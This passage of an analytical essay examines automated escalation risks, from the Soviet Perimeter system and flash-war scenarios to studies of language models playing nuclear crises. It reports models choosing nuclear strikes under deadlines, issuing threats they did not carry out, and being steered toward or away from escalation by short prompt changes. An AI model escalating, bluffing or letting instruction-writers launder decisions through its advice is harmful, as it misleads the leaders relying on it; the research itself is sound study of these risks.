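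*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) gives two examples of how a machine could in effect start a war. One is an automated reply to a cyberattack, and the other is a chance meeting between unmanned vehicles in the air or under water.

Intrusions into nuclear command systems would be the most dangerous to misjudge. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a series of wargames in which some groups of players had a cyber weapon that worked against the other side's nuclear command. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of those groups went on to launch a nuclear attack.

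### Perimeter

Soviet planners worried that an American first strike would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile specialist, told the interviewer John Hines in 1993 that American strategy was to strike first in a crisis to limit damage to the United States. The Soviet answer was a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand".

As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, someone first had to turn the system on. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, authority to launch passed to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker. Special command missiles could then fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the rest of the arsenal.

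Published accounts disagree about whether the officer was needed. The Moscow Times (2020) described Perimeter as a system that would trigger missile launches automatically. A RAND study of how nuclear war could start by accident calls it an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which could be true with or without an officer in the bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semiautomated. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, said that a fully automatic version was considered and rejected. His account is the most detailed from anyone with direct knowledge, so Perimeter was most likely automatic until the last step, which required a human. Nobody outside Russia can check whether this is still true. In November 2020 Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems, however advanced they already were.

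The double check matters because real attacks are rare. If a warning system gives a false alarm once every ten years and a real attack comes once every thousand, about 100 of every 101 alarms are false. A machine that retaliated on each alarm would almost certainly start the war it was built to deter. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a computer error and did not pass the warning on. Perimeter would not have reacted, because no bomb had gone off. But an accidental explosion combined with a broken telephone line could have made it react, just as the exploding bunker near Basra could have misled an Iraqi officer in 1991.

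Perimeter may even have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who is sure of retaliation after his own death can wait to see whether an alarm is real. This could still matter to Russia. According to *Early warning*, a page that tracks Russian forces, perhaps four of the country's new warning satellites were working in January 2026, and reliable detection would probably require ten.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter the United States. It could reassure only the few Soviet leaders who knew about it.

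### The flash war and the flash crash

In 2017 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research used the term "flash war" for a danger of shortening the time between decision and action. In the usual version of the argument, two opposing automated systems each respond to the other's reaction as a new provocation, and the exchange escalates too fast for either government to understand, let alone stop.

The model for this is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, in which, as Schwartz and Horowitz note, automated trading helped wipe out around a trillion dollars of value in minutes. A joint report by American regulators that September described how it happened. At 2:32 in the afternoon, an investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a major stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored price. High-speed traders bought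 many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the firm's program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, a few to a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

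So another machine stopped the crash, following a rule people had written in advance. It worked because every order for that contract passed through one exchange, which could stop all the traders at once. Countries at war have no such exchange, and a ship's sinking, unlike a trade, can't be cancelled. The nearest military equivalent is a limit that each side puts on its own weapons, which an enemy can exploit.

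Price and colleagues imagined a flash war set in May 2024. At 4:35 in the morning, a Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel in the South China Sea and sinks it. China's AI adviser cannot fire weapons but can start preparations in logistics, cyber operations and satellites. Within twelve minutes, its American counterpart reports these preparations. At 5:15, American leaders order a show of force. The Chinese system interprets this as the start of an attack and recommends striking first, and Chinese leaders agree at 5:20. By 6:24, a limited nuclear exchange has killed millions.

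People order every lethal step in this story. Only the preparation is automatic, which makes the story a closer parallel to July 1914 than a fight between robots would be, because secret Russian preparations alarmed Berlin days before any army attacked. The story is a warning rather than a forecast, though, since the plot was constructed so that a collision, Vietnamese maneuvers, a cancelled oil order and an anti-government protest would coincide around one morning.

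### Red lines in software

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which covers futures where all or almost all humans are killed, describes a version that does rely on robots. In this scenario, countries guard their borders with millions of AI-controlled drones. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening the rules for when the drones attack and writing those rules into the software. The rules cover little at first, but the counterattacks they require are excessive. One violation sets off a response that violates a more serious limit set by the other side, and the exchange escalates until a world war kills nearly everyone. Leaders find this process hard to reverse in practice, and trying to do so makes them look weak to their own citizens.

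The scenario depends on how many new attacks each automated attack sets off. Suppose each one crosses, on average, *r* further red lines and so triggers *r* new attacks. The expected total, counting the first, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1. That is two attacks when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles has an *r* close to zero. A rule that answers a stray drone by destroying the base it came from probably has an *r* well above 1 if the other side has a similar rule. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the machines reply with more force than they received, and speed determines only how quickly the total grows. The scenario also requires *r* to stay high while both sides run out of drones. Critch and Tsimerman present the scenario as a possibility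 to avoid and do not estimate how likely it is.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) includes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves.

China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, with little effect. American and Japanese warships then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defenses set to fully autonomous, and the Chinese only watched.

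Next, on its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent out submarine hunters, and China shot down the unmanned aircraft among them. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties, and China declared victory.

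RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. That is hard to see in this summary of the moves, where the worst steps look like human decisions. The summary also shows that nobody could tell what the AI-directed blockade was meant to communicate, and that the Chinese players seem to have considered destroying unmanned machines a mild step, while their opponents did not.

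RAND also concluded that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines were exposed to attack, as on the American and Japanese side, and most likely when those roles were reversed, as on the Chinese side. The drawback of the safer arrangement was that it left the United States and Japan reacting to Chinese moves. One game can suggest ideas like these but can't establish how often such a crisis would escalate.

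Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. They used automation to bind themselves, as an army does in Schelling's example when it burns the bridge behind it.

### Whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested that use of automation in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. The warning was vague at first, but then Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions Putin would decide whether to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

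Making the threat explicit had a clear effect. In the first experiment, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for ignoring it fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automation had a less consistent effect.

| Effect of automating the explicit threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
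|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.56 points, not significant |
| Willingness to defy it | Down; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation | Down, not significant | Support for defiance down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

Participants in the first experiment were told outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later two experiments left out that sentence, which made them harder tests.

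The members of Parliament, the most relevant group, gave the oddest result. Automation hardly changed their estimate of the danger, which was about 39 percent either way, but it made them somewhat readier to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Nine percent of 117 people is only about ten politicians, so the effect may not appear in a larger group.

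Participants in the experiments also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, an advantage automation would lack in a real crisis. A computer setting is much harder for an enemy to see than a burned bridge, and a government could announce that it had automated its missiles while secretly leaving a person in charge.

### Why automated defenses may cause less trouble

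Automated defenses can make a crisis calmer. As in the earlier example of crisis stability, a state that would lose less from a first strike can wait out a scare that might otherwise make it attack. Missile defenses that react in seconds can reduce that loss, and ones that wait for permission may not. (There is an old objection, that a country with a good enough shield might strike first and rely on it to stop the weakened reply. It applies to shields over whole countries much more than to a gun on a ship.)

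*Algorithmic Stability*, an experiment by the Washington research institute CSIS, found no sign that AI makes leaders more aggressive. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played through a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Only one of the two groups of players knew how advanced the rival's AI was. The groups' choices did not differ to a statistically significant degree, and most players in both mixed diplomacy and economic pressure with military steps.

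CSIS treats this result as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the evidence is weak. With 29 people split into two groups, only a very large difference between the groups would have been statistically significant. The players also made every decision themselves, so the game did not test how machines react to each other. It did reveal a practical danger in attacking a rival's military networks. The attack may blind the rival, and if the rival has a system like Perimeter, a loss of communications is one of the conditions for launching.

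Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), doubts that armies can automate as much as they do in flash-war stories. He argues from the economics of AI that automated prediction works well where there is plenty of representative data and people agree on what they want. Companies can often arrange this, but wars are rare and each one is different, the enemy tries to deceive you, and people on the same side disagree about the aims. Lindsay finds that nearly all of eight conditions that favor machine learning are hard to meet in combat. One is that the task should not change quickly, so AI that speeds up a war becomes less useful.

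He finds a precedent in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make its software reliable. Engineers could never test it under realistic conditions, and military software usually becomes reliable only after people repair it in the field. Programmers had flown to ships by helicopter to make such repairs, but a nuclear war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short a time to fix the software.

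AI has improved much since Lindsay wrote, and some of his examples of what it cannot do are out of date. But better models don't remove the disagreement about aims or supply data on wars that have never happened. A more serious problem is that his argument concerns whether automation works well, and governments can install systems that work badly. The Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mostly information that confirmed their fears, and according to Schwartz and Horowitz, the program contributed to a war scare in 1983.

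Lindsay's reasoning is also no objection to automating the ship's gun. Shooting down a missile is a narrow, well-defined task that engineers can test on a range. He expects automation to succeed in tasks like that and in routine work such as logistics, and to fail where someone must judge what an enemy intends. Commanders who follow his advice will automate interception and leave retaliation to people.

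### What governments have promised and what they have built

The United States, Britain, France and China have made commitments to limit AI in nuclear command. Russia has made no comparable pledge. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has not repudiated that statement. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* quotes a senior official saying that the administration "supports the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons", although the Pentagon would not say whether it was writing new guidance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that humanity's fate "cannot be left to an algorithm".

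These promises cover the decision to launch but not the information behind it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that the American plan for linking all military sensors and commanders uses AI to interpret incoming data, and that one of its priorities is to connect nuclear command to the same network. A president could keep full control of the decision and still make it in ten minutes based on a computer's mistaken summary. People also tend to trust such output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, and a later officer with a more impressive machine might not doubt it as Petrov did.

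Rules for other weapons are looser. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each shot. In 2018 China supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while the United States opposed a binding agreement and Russia had already said it would not follow one. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on such weapons, with Russia voting against. Guterres had set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty, but none is in force.

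Armed forces have used automatic guns and missile interceptors for decades, and AI companies have begun working on such defenses. Erskine and Miller describe a partnership between OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril, announced in December 2024, to improve air defenses. Fujimoto and Benz mention software that assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes targets to soldiers. No government has acknowledged fielding a system that would attack another country's territory without a human order.

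### The three tests

The tests from the theory of commitment cover how the losses from stopping change over time, who can authorize a stop, and whether the commitment interlocks with a rival's.

| | Automatic missile defense | Automatic cyber counterattack | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping | Almost nothing in peacetime; perhaps the ship once missiles are in the air | Almost nothing until the reply goes out, after which nobody can recall it | Low until the missiles fly, after which nobody can recall them |
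| Who can stop it | An operator, with seconds to act | Probably nobody in time | An officer in a bunker who has lost contact with the government |
| Interlock | Very little | Strong if the rival has the same kind of system | Weak, unless an attack cuts communications and an explosion follows |

Interceptors don't support premise 4. There may be a few seconds when nobody can stop them, but their owner would seldom want to, and they don't set off a rival's plans. Automatic counterattack systems do support it, because leaders could find that their country had carried out an attack they would have forbidden, and the rival's automated systems might already have struck back. There is little evidence that any state has built such a system, so for military AI the premise is mostly about what governments might choose to build.

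Automated defenses are easier to reverse than the mobilizations of 1914 were. Once the Tsar's telegrams had gone out, reversing the mobilization would have thrown his army into confusion, whereas a commander can switch an automated weapon out of automatic mode, and can do it again the next day. Leaving automatic mode becomes harder only if the armed forces come to depend on the automation, for example by giving up the crews who could do the work by hand, or if a leader has boasted about the red lines in the software.

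### Safeguards and what they cost

A military circuit breaker would make an automated system pause after a set number of shots, or whenever it was about to fire at something other than an incoming weapon. A limit on shots is dangerous for a missile defense, because an enemy who knows that the system stops after 20 targets will send 21. Keeping the limit secret removes that weakness, but a secret limit cannot reassure anyone. A pause is much less dangerous in a counterattack, because a state whose forces can survive the first blow loses little by replying ten minutes later. Circuit breakers therefore belong on retaliation, which also carries the greatest danger of runaway escalation.

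Hotlines, like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, weaken deterrence only slightly. A leader who can be reached loses the bargaining advantage of being out of contact, and an enemy might use a call to stall. The bigger problem is that a crisis can move too fast for a call to help. In Price and colleagues' story, Chinese leaders authorize their strike five minutes after the Americans order a show of force, when neither side yet understands what its own system has done. Governments might get more from talking beforehand, for instance by announcing when they will set their defenses to automatic during an exercise. Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures of this kind, which are easier to negotiate because they rely on openness instead of agreed limits. They may be the only measures available for now, since New START, the treaty that limited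 American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

Requiring a person to authorize each response is riskiest when time is shortest. The ship with 5 seconds to respond could be lost. In a nuclear war, the enemy could kill the person with the authority to retaliate. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan dealt with this risk by delegating launch authority to military commanders in some circumstances. A rogue or mistaken officer could then order a launch, but the decision still rests with a person who can doubt the sensors, as Petrov did.

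Keeping people in charge might also make a state's nuclear threats less believable, but Schwartz and Horowitz's results for members of Parliament suggest that the effect is small.

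## Language models in simulated crises

A person who must approve every response may still get advice from a machine. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser had only Moltke's word that the army could not turn east. A computer might have produced a rough version of General von Staabs's later charts that evening and made the Kaiser feel less bound by the plan. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues similarly that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate by analyzing sensor data faster, unless it raises false alarms.

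An AI adviser could also make a plan harder to abandon, if it tends to recommend acting before time runs out and officers are slow to question it. Most experiments on this use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) began this research with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which put five models in charge of invented countries and found that all five escalated. Later studies have added newer models, deadlines, thousands of repeated questions and ways to make a model more cautious.

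### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21.

One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their positions before the crisis, and the rest rose from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities.

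In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, but the game's accident rule, which occasionally raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, turned it into all-out war.

In about 650 decisions, no model ever chose any of the eight concessions. Models returned their forces to the starting line 45 times, and otherwise backing down meant using less force. (The Tsar's switch from general to partial mobilization on 29 July would count as using less force, so the models were not incapable of what he did.)

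The rules explain some of this. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore nearly always lost territory, and the scoring gave no credit for keeping the peace. Still, none of the players that were losing badly tried a small concession to see what would happen.

### What a deadline did

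Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, players knew that the game would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns and that whoever was ahead on territory would win. These shorter deadlines are the closest experimental counterpart to a mobilization timetable, because a player who waits too long loses.

The average level of action below uses Payne's numbers for the steps of the ladder. The models were not given these numbers. A full conventional assault is 80, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward is 175, and a first nuclear strike is 450.

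| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, deadline | Average level of action, no deadline | Average level of action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a contest over mineral deposits that ended on turn 15, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", fired a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

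Claude and Gemini acted much as before, and had already been playing at the level that GPT-5.2 reached only under pressure. Claude's results got worse mainly because it lost all three games against GPT-5.2, after winning all three without a deadline. So the finding that a deadline makes language models more dangerous comes from GPT-5.2 alone, one of the three models tested.

Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Some scenarios strongly encouraged the use of nuclear weapons. In one, players read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that with national annihilation as the alternative, "all options must be considered". A model that uses nuclear weapons after reading this may be responding to the wording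 of the scenario.

The contest over minerals is better evidence because its instructions did not mention nuclear weapons, yet GPT-5.2 used them in both games it played there. Payne reports that in early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even when the story said survival depended on striking first. This suggests the deadline mattered more than the wording, though Payne does not report how many such rounds there were.

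In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate its support for an invasion from 0 to 100. He varied seven details of the situation independently, so that each one's effect could be measured separately, including whether the window of opportunity was "closing soon" or "stable for a year". High public support for the war raised the score by about 26 points, and good odds of victory raised it by about 23. The closing window had little effect by itself, and that effect was statistically significant in only two of five scenarios.

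Both results can be right. "Closing soon" is vague, whereas Payne's players knew the exact turn on which they would lose everything. The studies also used different models, and Chupilkin found that two more capable ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, gave the closing window more weight. If that trend has continued, current models may respond to urgency more than his main results suggest, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

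Unlike Moltke's timetable, Payne's deadline came from outside, and neither player had started anything that would be harmful to stop. A model could drop from nuclear threats to the starting line in a single turn. It lost territory by doing so, but it would have lost the same territory if it had never made the threats. The games therefore test time pressure, but they provide very little evidence about premise 2, which requires that a player's own earlier commitment make stopping harmful.

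### Threats between models

In the games, the models often tried to make commitments of the kind Schelling described. They issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and only 27 percent led the rival to de-escalate on the next turn. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats but often didn't follow through, and its opponents came to ignore them. This later helped GPT-5.2, because Gemini twice dismissed its warnings just before a devastating attack.

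Payne also describes a "credibility trap", in which two players who believe each other's threats escalate faster. When Claude played itself, both sides rated the other as highly credible, and the game ended in seven turns. GPT-5.2 also rated its own copy as highly credible, but that game lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling. The actions each side expected from the other seem to have mattered more than how firmly it expected them, though two games are weak evidence.

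### How much the setup decides

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a similar game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute, but let the models set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The models found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models began launching nuclear weapons.

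The researchers ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the escalation came from the models or from the game. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, favor a different explanation, that models learn from text containing much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. Both explanations could be partly right. An order to win may be enough to make a model use the coercive strategies it learned in training.

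The difference matters to a general staff because it always plans with an objective, so the version that went nuclear is closer to how an armed force would use such a model. But a real government would normally include survival among its objectives. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense institute RUSI, describes other AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining. In Payne's game, by contrast, every contest between two models had to produce a winner.

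### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions many times instead of running a long game. A long game shows how a crisis develops, but so much happens in it that the cause of any one decision is hard to find. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to make 9,514 prompts, then gave each one to eight models five times.

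On questions about escalation, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, a model from another Chinese company. Nuclear use alone stayed below 2 percent for every model.

That is far below Payne's 95 percent partly because the two figures count different things, and a small risk in each answer adds up over a crisis. If two players each make 15 decisions, with an independent 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon in each decision, the chance that at least one of them uses a nuclear weapon is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and from the way real or simulated players respond to each other, which a single question leaves out.

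The study also tested pressure by adding sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The choice of country mattered more. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference isn't necessarily bias, since nuclear states have different doctrines, which the models often cited.

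The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Unlike a railway timetable, such a model can give a different answer each time it is consulted. That could weaken commitment to a plan, because an officer who asks twice will often see an alternative. It could also let an officer who has already decided keep asking until he gets the answer he wants. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, puts "decision laundering" first among five dangers of wargames that use language models, and argues that no such game should influence planning without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

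### Making a model less escalatory

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that such warnings go too far. They ran a version of the eight-country, 14-day game that Rivera and colleagues had designed, and tried changes that an officer with no technical training could make. One was to lower the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The others added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

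| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | 8% |
| Model told to write out how to balance its aims against unwanted reactions | 28% |
| Model told to write out ways to de-escalate | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear strikes. These are large effects for little effort. The summary of research had the smallest effect, so giving a model information about escalation seems to help less than prompting it to consider its own next move.

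The experiment used one small model, Mistral 7B, and started from a neutral situation with no invasion or deadline. Elbaum and Panter reasonably chose a model with little safety training as a hard test, but nobody has shown that the same instruction would have restrained GPT-5.2 on turn 15. They also did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was restrained without being told to be, and it lost every open-ended game against another model. A staff that kept losing exercises would be tempted to delete the instruction.

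An even larger problem is that if 50 words can make a model less likely to escalate, another 50 can probably make it more likely to, as League and Dawson's change of objective seems to have done. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, also found that some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English. Whoever writes a model's instructions therefore partly controls its advice, and that person may be a contractor the head of government has never heard of.

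### Whether officers would follow the advice

Bad advice does harm only if people follow it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst usually then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer.

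In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. If we count only rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjust for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the figures are about 8 and 18 percent. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

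The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates their distrust. It covers about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it may include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. But real crews do sometimes reject correct information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a computer that had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

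The result is encouraging about the training of young officers, but the cadets may have learned caution from using chatbots and not from the army. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become common. A cadet could also check the wing shape against a guide, but an adviser's claim that a rival will attack within two days is harder to check. The person hearing that claim may be a 60-year-old minister who has never trained with the system.

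### From games to real staffs

The models in all these simulations had nothing to lose, and so far as anyone knows they felt none of the fear that made Moltke weep. Human players don't risk death in wargames either, and they also escalate. Proud Prophet, an American wargame of 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). The game shocked its participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that governments could control a nuclear war once it began. In CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most participants felt "a natural pull to escalate" even though they expected to gain little by it.

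So studies would have to show that models escalate more than people do in the same game, not just that they escalate, and there is little evidence on that. One earlier study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to their scenarios, so nobody knows whether generals would have chosen nuclear options more or less often than the models, which chose them 8 to 23 percent of the time.

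The results also go out of date quickly. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, and by November 2026 its successors included Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. That month, Fitoussi informally tested whether models would destroy a missile battery if the strike would also kill 1,000 civilians (*I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, 2026). Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the civilians were Iranian and in none when they were American. Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not show this pattern.

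The best reply to these objections is that armed forces will use the models anyway, so any tendency that many models share could affect real decisions. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that defense attachés from NATO countries played through an Arctic crisis in November 2025 against a Russia run by an AI system. Kahn and colleagues describe American commanders using AI in the war against Iran to find and pass on targets much faster. Human advisers at least tend to disagree with each other, as when Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg sent Vienna opposite messages on the same day. If the same model had drafted both messages, they might have contained the same mistake.

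I find this reply convincing about nuclear threats. Every model in the benchmark recommended them fairly often but almost never recommended nuclear use, and officers who read such advice every day could come to see a nuclear threat as an ordinary move. I find the reply less convincing about deadlines, which changed the behavior of only one of Payne's three models.

Simulating 1914 itself would not help much, because language models were trained on histories of the war and may simply repeat them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions one such simulation, WarAgent, which replayed the First World War with language models. A better test of premise 2, which none of these experiments ran, would use an invented crisis in which a state has begun to mobilize and faces a penalty for stopping. The researchers would vary only the size of the penalty and see when the model advised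 stopping, then give officers the advice and see whether they took it.

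## Compute contracts and data-center construction

The simulated crises had no penalty for stopping, but AI companies have signed contracts that impose a financial one. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended the filing it needed to sell shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic owes some of the money even if it never uses the capacity.

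### Why companies buy years ahead

A data center needs land, a grid connection, cooling and many thousands of chips, and whoever builds it wants to know who will pay. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means actual growth should be higher about nine times in ten.

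A company that can rent extra capacity at short notice should commit to much less in advance. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 1 under a long contract and earns 2 if customers want it, which they will with probability *p*. If the company can't rent later, the unit is worth buying when 2*p* is more than 1, so the company should keep adding units until the last one has an even chance of being useful. If it could rent the same unit at short notice for 1.25, the long contract would save it an expected 1.25*p* in rent, so *p* would have to be above 80 percent to justify the contract's cost of 1.

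Anthropic buys computing under both short-term and multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at a significantly higher price than it pays under its multi-year contracts. These purchases were one of two main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Losses like this give a company a reason to sign longer contracts.

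Anthropic's customers have made few promises in return. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

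### What it costs to leave

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts are take-or-pay. If the company spends less than the agreed minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The table combines the exit terms Zinner describes with the amounts in the 2 November amendment, as reported by Sean (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

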